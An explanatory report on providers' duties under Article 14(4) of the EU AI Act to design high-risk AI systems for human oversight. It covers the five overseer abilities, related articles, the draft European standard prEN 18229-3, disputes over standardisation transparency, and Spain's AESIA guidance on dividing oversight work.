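# Provider duties to design high-risk AI for human oversight under Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act

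## What Article 14(4) requires of providers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act bans nine practices, leaves most AI systems largely unregulated, and applies its heaviest duties to high-risk AI systems. A system can qualify as high-risk under Annex III or Annex I, each with conditions and exceptions. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use; the European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and AI can qualify if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one.

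High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Article 14 covers human oversight, in which people watch a system in use and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14(4) lists five things these people must be able to do and makes the system's provider responsible for enabling them to do so.

If a software company develops a program that marks university essays and sells it under its own brand, the company is the provider. A university that buys the program and uses it to mark exams is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and in a professional capacity. The lecturer it assigns to check the marks is the overseer (the Act has no single word for the role). If the university had instead commissioned its own program and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

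The program is still high-risk even with the lecturer present. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out, human involvement does not affect a system's status because it cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. Oversight is instead a condition of selling a high-risk system lawfully.

### The five abilities

The wording below follows *Article 14* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act. The essay-marking features illustrate what a provider could deliver, but the article doesn't prescribe any of them.

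Under point (a), the lecturer must understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and be able to monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. She can get most of that understanding from documents that, for example, give accuracy figures for each subject and essay length, or state that the company never tested the program on students writing in a second language. To monitor the system, she needs live information. The company could build a screen that compares this week's spread of marks with the spread in testing and flags essays unlike any in the test set. Because she must be able to address faults as well as detect them, she also needs a way to act on what she notices, such as a function that holds back a suspect batch and reports it.

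Under point (b), the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This applies particularly to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as an essay-marking program does. A warning in the manual is the easiest response, but "remain" suggests reminders during the work. The program could hide its mark until the lecturer has entered her own, or show her from time to time how often she has accepted its marks unchanged. Point (b) requires only awareness, and whether awareness changes what people do is an empirical question.

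Point (c) requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". If the program prints 0.7 beside an essay, she has to know whether that is a mark, a rank within the class or the program's confidence in its own mark. A provider can deal with much of this by labelling the scale clearly and showing a margin of error. It could also highlight the passages that raised or lowered the mark, but this helps only if the highlights reflect how the program reached its result. The word "available" suggests that providers must use existing methods but need not invent new ones.

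Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding a mark means leaving it unused, while overriding it means replacing it with a human mark. Reversing a mark is harder because it has already taken effect. The student has the grade, and the university's records system may have refused her a place on next year's course because of it. To support reversal, a provider has to keep earlier versions of each result and send corrections to every connected system that received the wrong one. Because the duty applies to each particular situation, a setting that only switches the program off for the whole university would not be enough, since the lecturer could not use it to take a single odd essay out of the queue and mark it by hand.

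Finally, under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define "safe state", but a workable reading is a condition in which the halted system causes no unacceptable harm, including harm from the halt itself. For the essay marker, that could mean that no half-processed batch reaches students and every unfinished essay goes into a queue for human marking. The problem is much harder for machines that move or keep a patient alive, because cutting the power may be more dangerous than leaving them running.

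### How the paragraph fits into Article 14

Article 14(4) begins by referring back to the three paragraphs before it. The basic design duty is in Article 14(1), which requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers therefore have to build oversight into the system from the start, and cannot meet this duty by just adding a chapter on supervision to the manual once the product is finished.

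Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Accuracy is a separate requirement under Article 15, so a provider cannot sell an inaccurate essay-marking system and rely on lecturers to catch its errors. Oversight must also address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition of that term, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers departures from the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Lecturers approving marks without reviewing them in the last week of term would be an example.

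Article 14(3) sorts oversight measures into two types. The provider builds the first type into the system where technically feasible. It identifies the second type for the deployer to carry out. For example, the company might specify that a second examiner must read every essay near the pass mark, and the university would find the examiner. A provider may use either type or both. In each case it must identify the measure before the system reaches the market, so it cannot leave the university to work out what oversight the product needs. A Spanish supervisory guide gives worked examples of how to divide oversight between the two types.

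The measures must also match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. Autonomy affects the form oversight takes. A human in the loop must act before each output takes effect, while a human on the loop watches a running system and can step in. An essay-marking system that only proposes marks keeps the lecturer in the loop. If it released marks directly to students, the lecturer would be on the loop and would rely far more on the stop function and the means of reversing marks.

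Paragraph 4 requires providers to enable the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". This phrase clearly governs how much a provider must do under each point. For example, a surgical robot must halt faster than an essay-marking system, which can take a minute. It is less clear whether a provider may drop a point altogether. The phrase comes before the whole list, so arguably a point with no sensible application to a given product requires nothing. But the provider would have to justify the omission on the basis of risk, autonomy and context. Cost or inconvenience alone looks like a weak reason, given the aim in paragraph 2. Paragraph 4 is much less specific than Article 14(5), which adds a separate check by two people for remote biometric identification, with an exception for some public authorities.

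### Limits the system itself cannot lift

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the binding articles and guide their interpretation without creating duties of their own. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* gives the one that belongs to Article 14, and it contains an idea missing from the article itself. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that a system has built-in operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that it responds to the human operator. (The Act elsewhere defines "operator" as any business in the supply chain, which can hardly be the meaning here. The recital must have in mind the person at the controls.)

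This is a reason to keep the limit outside the component it limits. The company could train its essay marker never to publish a failing grade without approval, but the safeguard would then depend on the same program whose errors it is meant to contain. A sturdier design would put publication in separate software that requires the lecturer's credentials, and give the marker no access to them. The marker would then have no means of publishing, however badly it behaved. A stop function should also work independently of the program it stops, because a halt command that the program must process correctly may fail just when the overseer needs it.

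Recital 73 also describes mechanisms that guide and inform overseers, so that they can decide whether, when and how to intervene. A stop button with no indication of when to press it would not meet that description. Because the recital applies "where appropriate", the provider of a simple scoring tool that cannot act on its own scores could reasonably do less here than the provider of a system that acts.

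### The articles that share the work

The five abilities also depend on duties in several other articles. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must repeatedly identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate them, choose measures to address them, and test. It should use this process to choose its oversight measures. If the company's analysis shows that its program marks unusual but excellent essays too low, that finding determines what the lecturer's screen must flag. Article 9 also requires providers to first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and then control those they cannot eliminate.

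Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, as may somewhat larger "small mid-caps" since July 2026. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that deployers can monitor its operation and authorities can reconstruct what happened. Outside remote biometric identification, Article 12 does not expressly require a record of each human override, but a provider that doesn't log overrides will struggle to show that anyone used the ability in point (d).

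The instructions for use are the most direct link to Article 14(4), as they contain most of what point (a) requires an overseer to understand. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must set out the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it, known or foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures, including the technical aids to interpretation, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. For point (c), the appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, matches explainability techniques to individual clauses of Article 13.

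The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system according to them, and keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that even correct use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The 2026 amendments softened the Act's general duty on staff AI literacy, but Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, notes that the more specific training requirement for overseers remains.

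Neither the provider nor the deployer can fulfil the other's duties. Even a perfect override function is of little use to a lecturer whose head of department forbids her to use it, and the provider cannot prevent that. The deployer's duties, in turn, depend heavily on the provider's instructions for use. A university that follows vague instructions may comply with much of Article 26 even though its lecturer does not know what to look for, in which case the provider is at fault.

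### Assessment and penalties

The provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, to show whether it meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including exam marking, the provider does this itself. Biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority. An Annex I product goes through the procedure in its own product law, which also has to cover Article 14 and the other AI requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists both steps among the Article 16 obligations.

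No outsider therefore has to examine the essay marker's oversight design before students receive their first marks. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, may examine it later, and the provider's main evidence would then be its technical documentation. Harmonised standards would make the self-assessment more predictable, since following one gives a presumption of conformity. But by October 2026 only a standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

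The Act sets no separate fine for breaching Article 14, but a provider that sells a non-compliant system also breaches Article 16, for which Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Deployers who breach Article 26 face the same maximum, as the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence notes in its deployer handbook. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended that rule to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million, while a company with the same turnover but too many employees to qualify risks up to €15 million.

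National authorities will impose most of these fines. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, will impose them for the systems it supervises directly, which are mainly systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same developer. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks and serve as a base for many products. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with its decisions.

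### Dates, existing systems and missing guidelines

These requirements do not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. The legislators cited late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. They did not change the text of Article 14.

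They did change how it applies to some products. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where Article 14 no longer applies directly. For the Annex I products it still covers directly, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where product law already protects people at least as well. In those cases, it may limit individual requirements, including Article 14. Medical device makers therefore cannot yet be certain how much of the article will apply to them.

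The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider lawfully placed the first unit of that type and model on the market before that date. If the company sells its first essay-marking system in November 2027, it may keep selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 14, but a significant redesign in 2029 would make the full set of requirements apply. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. Private deployers have no such deadline, so an old system with poor controls could lawfully stay in use indefinitely.

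As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, more than three months after the original deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). That draft helps a company decide whether its system is high-risk, but its opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), leaves the question of how to comply to further guidelines. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and, since the amendment, Article 26 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) promised guidance on a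 broad range of practical issues during 2026. The guidelines on the requirements would not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

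## The draft European standard on human oversight

Until the Commission issues its guidelines, the most detailed indication of what Article 14 could mean in engineering terms is a draft European standard, prEN 18229-3:2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a preview from the German standards body, includes the table of contents; the full text is for sale. Roughly half of the draft's 30 or so pages deal with oversight and its documentation. The headings show which problems the drafters address and in what order, but not how strict the requirements are.

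### How a standard acquires legal effect

The AI Act sets goals and leaves much of the engineering detail to standards, as EU product legislation has done since 1985. A standard has to pass through several stages before it gives the presumption of conformity.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN. It made a first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had become law. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards lists human oversight among the ten areas it asked them to cover. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and experts join it through their national bodies. Commission officials attend as observers to explain the Act and point out problems early, but they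 do not draft or vote.

A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and send comments. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the enquiry for the draft on quality management lasts 12 weeks, and partner and liaison organisations can also comment. Approval depends on the number of members in favour and the populations they represent. The drafters then work through the comments, the members normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

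A published standard has effect under the Act only after the Commission has reviewed it and, if satisfied, cited it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity then applies, and an authority that doubts a system built to the standard has to prove its case. The European Commission restated in its draft request that the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

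The standard is voluntary. A provider may design its own oversight measures and explain in its technical documentation how they satisfy Article 14, but it then has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption of conformity. For biometric systems under Annex III, a provider that does not fully apply the relevant harmonised standards must also have a notified body assess the system.

The Commission's review could be especially difficult for a standard on human oversight. In its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A logging function can meet these criteria fairly easily. Oversight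 is harder to test because an inspector can check that an override button works, but the button's value depends on whether the person overseeing the system, who may be tired, notices the error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that standards and quality thresholds suit documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, while effective human oversight is a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

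### Time to react

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a database of standards, describes the draft as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The main part, clause 5, covers risk management before displays and controls. "Reaction timeframe" follows "Identification of risk scenarios". This order is sensible because a provider needs to know how long a fault takes to cause harm before it can choose between an alarm and a monthly review.

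The draft has a clause on "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently accept that some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. Software that disconnects a power line within milliseconds would be an example. Article 14 contains no exemption for fast systems, and the clause's heading alone does not create one. A provider of such a system could still set fixed limits of the kind recital 73 describes and let people review events afterwards. The final wording will determine whether that is enough for the presumption of conformity. Another clause deals with "Overload and conflict", and one after it with the review of oversight assignments.

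The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Software that watches students through their webcams during an online exam and looks for signs of cheating can illustrate the difference. (Annex III covers this use; the example does not come from the draft.)

With retrospective review, the invigilator starts work after the exam. She sees a list of flagged incidents with the recordings and the software's scores, and ideally a sample of students the software did not flag. This can work well if the software only flags incidents and the university waits for her decision before it acts. It cannot help an innocent student whom the software has locked out halfway through the exam.

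With alert-triggered intervention, the invigilator can do other things until the software detects, say, a second voice in a student's room. She then sees that student's video, the reason for the alert and the time left before the software pauses the exam. If the pause comes after 60 seconds, the system has to let her receive the alert, understand it and respond within that minute. Her view is limited because she gets no alert when the software fails to recognise something as unusual.

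Continuous monitoring means the invigilator watches throughout the exam. Her screen shows all the students, the software's current rating of each, and the condition of the software. She might notice a fault that no single alert would reveal, such as a tendency to flag everyone in a badly lit room. But staying attentive to 40 video feeds for three hours is a lot to expect of anyone.

A provider could combine all three. The choice also depends on how many alerts each invigilator has to handle. If a dozen arrive at once and only one invigilator is on duty, most of the flagged students do not really have a human overseer, even if the design documents specify a one-minute response.

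### From the headings to the five abilities

The draft includes an annex that sets out how its clauses correspond to the Act. The mapping below rests on the headings alone.

| Article 14(4) | Closest headings in the draft | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | 5.3, the three categories of measure; 5.6.2, training material; 6.1, instructions for use | Monitoring has ample space; capacities and limitations have no heading of their own |
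| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | 5.5.1, awareness; 5.5.2, testing | Testing goes beyond the Act's wording |
| (c) Interpret the output | 5.6.1, interpretation support; 5.6.2, training material | Close |
| (d) Not use, disregard, override or reverse | 5.7.2, disregard; 5.7.3, override; 5.7.4, reverse | Close, but no separate heading for deciding not to use the system |
| (e) Intervene or stop | 5.3.3, alert-triggered intervention; 5.7.5, safe state transition | Close; the headings do not mention a stop button |

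Because the presumption of conformity is limited, the gap under point (a) means that a provider following this standard alone may have no presumption for the duty to explain a system's capacities and limitations. That material seems to belong in a companion draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, so providers will probably need both.

On point (b), VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from the German electrical engineering association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the aims of oversight, although the Act requires only awareness. The draft's heading "Testing for automation bias" suggests a call for evidence of what people do, and experiments on mammogram reading give an idea of what such a test can involve. But the two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page, compared with more than two pages for remote biometric identification,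 so they can hardly contain a detailed test method.

Training is the deployer's duty, but the clause on training material appears under "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", so the drafters seem to expect the provider to contribute at least the part that explains the outputs.

Article 14(4)(d) puts disregarding, overriding and reversing into a single phrase, whereas the draft gives each function its own clause. The exam software might let the invigilator ignore a flag (disregard) or change "suspected" to "cleared" (override), but offer no way to reopen a locked exam and restore the lost time (reverse). Separate clauses would make it harder for a provider to present the first two functions as covering the third. The words "safe state transition" concern how a system gets from running to halted, and machine-safety standards have long distinguished an immediate power cut from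 a controlled stop.

Clause 5.8 covers the double check for remote biometric identification under Article 14(5), including mechanisms to keep the manual reviewers independent. Clause 5.4 covers measures that the deployer implements under Article 14(3), which the Act allows where they are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". The draft has headings for the conditions on such measures, for "Limitations on residual risk" and for notifications that the deployer implements. If the final standard keeps the limits on residual risk, a provider could no longer leave a serious danger in its product and instruct the university to supervise closely. That would go beyond the Act's text, and is perhaps the draft's most consequential addition.

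### A late draft

Human oversight had no standard of its own until 2026. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) still described a combined draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The working group had just sent its final version to the Commission for review. In March, the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), approved a project for a new Part 3, whose scope still included transparency. DIN's project record, dated 29 May, covers only human oversight.

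By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The Commission's February 2025 review of all the drafts had found problems with their structure and scope, which may partly explain the split. Part numbers in older commentary may differ, since VDE's article discusses oversight under Part 1, and Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness.

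The split came while CEN and CENELEC were trying to speed up their work on AI standards. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, but does not name the drafts. The working groups could still comment before the enquiry. If the enquiry succeeded, the members would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address comments in the standard's next version.

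That last step saves months but sacrifices some quality. If the oversight draft takes this route, a serious flaw that a national body points out during the enquiry could still appear in the first published edition. The Commission could refuse to cite a flawed standard, but that would bring back the delay the measures were meant to avoid.

The enquiry on the draft oversight standard began in summer 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British version to 30 July. DIN published the German edition on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result, and the draft has no legal effect.

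The draft quality management standard failed its enquiry in January 2026, missing the approval threshold on both the number of members in favour and population, and attracted 1,288 comments. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported on 10 July that members had since approved it in a formal vote, and Luxembourg's data sheet of the same month lists it as published. A draft can therefore recover from a failed enquiry, but this one took about half a year. At the same pace, if the oversight draft failed, its publication would slip to spring 2027, leaving the Commission about eight months for its review before Article 14 starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. Providers that wait for the citation before designing their oversight functions would take a considerable risk.

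### The international alternatives

Two international documents cover similar topics. The draft ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. According to ISS's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), it is for organisations of all types and extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200. National bodies voted on the draft until February 2026, and the Luxembourg data sheet still listed it as under development in July.

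ISO/IEC TS 8200, from 2024, covers the controllability of automated systems, including how people can observe a system's state, move it into another state and take over control, and the resources the handover takes. A designer could use these ideas for the safe state clause, because it is easy to specify the halted state and forget that somebody must then take charge.

ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance and may help a university organise its invigilators as much as it helps the software company. The European draft contains requirements as well as guidance and is mainly for the company. Neither international document gives a presumption of conformity by itself. An international standard can give one if CEN and CENELEC adopt it as a European standard and the Commission cites it, which may happen with ISO/IEC 24970, a joint project on logging. But the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, the international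 standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. A provider can still use ISO/IEC 42105 as supporting evidence in its technical documentation.

### Private standards and public rights

The drafters of the oversight standard have to decide how far safety may depend on an overseer's vigilance. This is partly a judgement about the rights of students, patients or job applicants, whereas most decisions in a plug standard can be left to engineers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objects to private bodies making such judgements largely out of public view. By its count, reported by Euronews (2025), corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts working on AI in the national body in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands.

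In the group's report, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on a specific outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a provider could supply every function in clause 5.7 and still have a system that overseers hardly ever correct. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, calls for a system in which "no delegation of lawmaking takes place" and societal groups have real influence on standards.

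In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, states that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. That seems too strong for most Annex III providers, who will assess their own systems and can use their own documents to argue that they comply. But a small company without specialist lawyers may find that following the standard is its only practical option.

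In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested. In its reply, the Commission accepted a duty to disclose such standards, but only after they are cited in the Official Journal. It argued that they have no legal effect before then, and that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process.

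The Commission interprets the public's right to see a standard as beginning when it is too late to comment on the draft. In practice, access is a little more open. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft's page on the British comment site, invites people to read the text and comment, though it shows only four comments.

The Commission also defended the involvement of industry. It said that standards need people who know how to build these systems, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers from JTC 21. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. According to ETUC's newsletter, the survey drew 146 replies from 195 eligible participants, with no guarantee that they were representative. A headcount also shows little about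 who has the time to write and defend a draft. The Commission pays towards the participation of some groups, including an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, but these sums cover standards work in every field.

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents stay within the participating organisations. In a reply annexed to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national bodies. They also mentioned a dedicated website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts went beyond what was customary for other standards.

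The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review before approval was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of non-binding suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then, the German enquiry on the oversight draft had been closed for seven weeks.

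## Who builds which safeguard in Spain's welfare and insulin pump examples

While the European standard on oversight is still a draft, some of the most concrete official advice on who should do what comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, which published a set of practical guides in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The guides came out of a national sandbox, in which companies tried out AI systems under controlled conditions with support from the authorities. AESIA is also one of Spain's market surveillance authorities, so companies that sell there have a reason to read the guides.

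One of the guides covers Article 14. AESIA (2025) describes it in the preface as introductory support, without legal force, until harmonised standards arrive. The text dates from 10 December 2025, and AESIA promised to update it once the Digital Omnibus became law. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so it didn't make the guide's advice on dividing the work out of date. The introduction to the English version mistakenly describes the document as a guide on transparency, apparently because someone copied the passage from a sister guide.

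### The two systems

AESIA explains its advice with two invented systems and warns readers not to treat them as specifications.

The welfare system uses data about a family and its application to predict the family's short-term risk of social exclusion and propose an amount of aid. The deployer is a public authority, and the overseer is the official who handles the application. The system is high-risk under Annex III even if it only makes proposals. Draft guidance from the European Commission gives a similar example of a system that assesses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and makes a recommendation.

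The insulin pump records a patient's blood sugar, activity, pulse and blood oxygen, and uses them to work out a dose. The hospital is the deployer and the doctor is the overseer. As a medical device, the pump comes under Annex I.

AESIA's companion guide of examples (2025) describes both systems differently. There, the welfare system directly determines who gets aid and how much, and the pump delivers insulin automatically. In the oversight guide, an official validates each amount, and a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient fills the pump. The two guides describe different products, because a pump that responds to blood sugar minute by minute cannot wait for a doctor to approve every dose. A provider therefore has to choose the form of oversight before it designs the product, because approval is very hard to add afterwards.

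### How AESIA divides the work

The table follows the oversight guide. AESIA gives no examples for some of the deployers' tasks, so those entries are based on its general rules or Article 26.

| Measure | Provider | Welfare authority | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and explanations | Separate views for decision-makers, technicians and the people affected | Checks proposals against its aid policy | Follows patients' readings and handles alerts |
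| Level of autonomy | Mechanisms for each level | Chooses the level; an official validates each award | Chooses the level; a doctor validates each dose |
| Stopping | Immediate deactivation, explained in the manual | Plans how to process applications without the system | Plans how to treat patients without the pump |
| Records | Automatic log of the proposed and the final decision | Keeps and reviews the log | Keeps and reviews the log |
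| Governance and training | Governance guides, manuals, a test mode with deliberate errors | Adapts the guides to its departments; trains and tests officials | Trains and tests staff; trains patients; takes special care with new versions |

The explanations show how much work the first row involves. The official should be able to see whether the proposals comply with the aid policy, how often the predicted exclusion actually occurred, and whether similar families receive similar proposals. Technicians need the same information in technical terms. Families should learn why they received a certain amount or nothing, and what would have changed the result. The explanation for families goes beyond Article 14(4), because applicants are not overseers. But a family that sees the system used the wrong income figure can point out an error the official missed.

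AESIA asks for more detailed records than Article 12 expressly requires, because the log must contain both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. If officials changed only three of 2,000 proposals, either the system is excellent or they have stopped checking. The log can't show which explanation is right, but without it nobody would know there was a pattern to investigate.

Two parts of AESIA's division fit the Act less well. Of the 32 documents the guide lists, it assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both. Eight of the deployer's documents set out what the system must do on matters such as data, accuracy and cybersecurity. It makes sense for an authority that commissions its own software to write these, but a hospital that buys a finished pump has no such role. Under the Act, the provider is responsible for meeting these requirements whatever the customer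 asked for.

AESIA also leaves the level of autonomy to the deployer, but the provider has to match its oversight measures to that level before the system reaches the market. If the provider supplies a setting that lets the welfare system issue decisions without an official, it needs suitable oversight measures for that setting too. Alternatively, it could leave the setting out and rule out such use in the instructions. The deployer can then choose only among the levels that the provider has designed for.

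### What "when technically feasible" requires

Under Article 14(3), the provider builds measures into the system "when technically feasible", but may rely on "either one or both" of the two types of measure. AESIA does not explain "when technically feasible", which might limit how much a provider can leave to the deployer.

On a lenient reading, the provider may choose freely, and the phrase only excuses it from building what is impossible. The words "either one or both" support this reading. On a strict reading, the provider must build whatever is feasible and may leave only the rest to the deployer. Article 14 does not state this order of priority, but Article 9(5) comes close. It puts information and, where appropriate, training for deployers last, after safer design and control measures, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

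The provider can probably choose whether software or the manual enforces a second person's check of a decision, but it must be able to defend that choice. The check is a risk control, and Article 9(5) does not specify which of the two has to enforce it. But the provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, taking into account the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer and the context in which people will use the system. A provider that relies on the manual therefore has to argue that the risk is acceptable in a welfare office with a backlog and staff turnover.

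Some measures plainly belong to the deployer, because a provider cannot hire a second official, give her the authority to disagree with her manager, or examine a patient. But a screen that blocks a letter and a maximum dose are ordinary software, and a provider would struggle to call either infeasible. The expense of building them is not a technical obstacle, although the Act's references to proportionality leave some room for cost. The draft European standard has headings on conditions for deployer-implemented measures and on residual risk, and may eventually divide measures more clearly between provider and deployer.

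### A second look at refusals

Suppose the provider of the welfare system finds in testing that the system too often proposes refusing families with irregular incomes, and decides that a second official must examine every refusal. (This example is not AESIA's.) The provider could build this check into the system or specify it as a measure for the deployer to implement.

If the provider builds in the second official's check, the software sends each refusal to a second official with a different login and holds the letter until both have decided. It hides the first official's decision until the second has entered her own, and it logs who decided what and when. If the provider leaves the check to the deployer, the provider states in the manual that a second official must examine each refusal before the letter goes out, but the software does not check that this happens.

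Both versions require the same work from the same people, but with only the instruction, the software sends the letter whether or not a second official has checked the decision. If an office refuses 1,000 applications a month and skips the check in one case out of ten, 100 families receive a refusal that only one official has seen. Unless the office keeps its own records, nobody can identify those families, so it cannot review their files. The provider may not learn that its safeguard is failing, and an inspector would find little evidence beyond a correct manual. The second opinion may also be less independent, because a busy official can tell a colleague what she has decided and ask him to agree.

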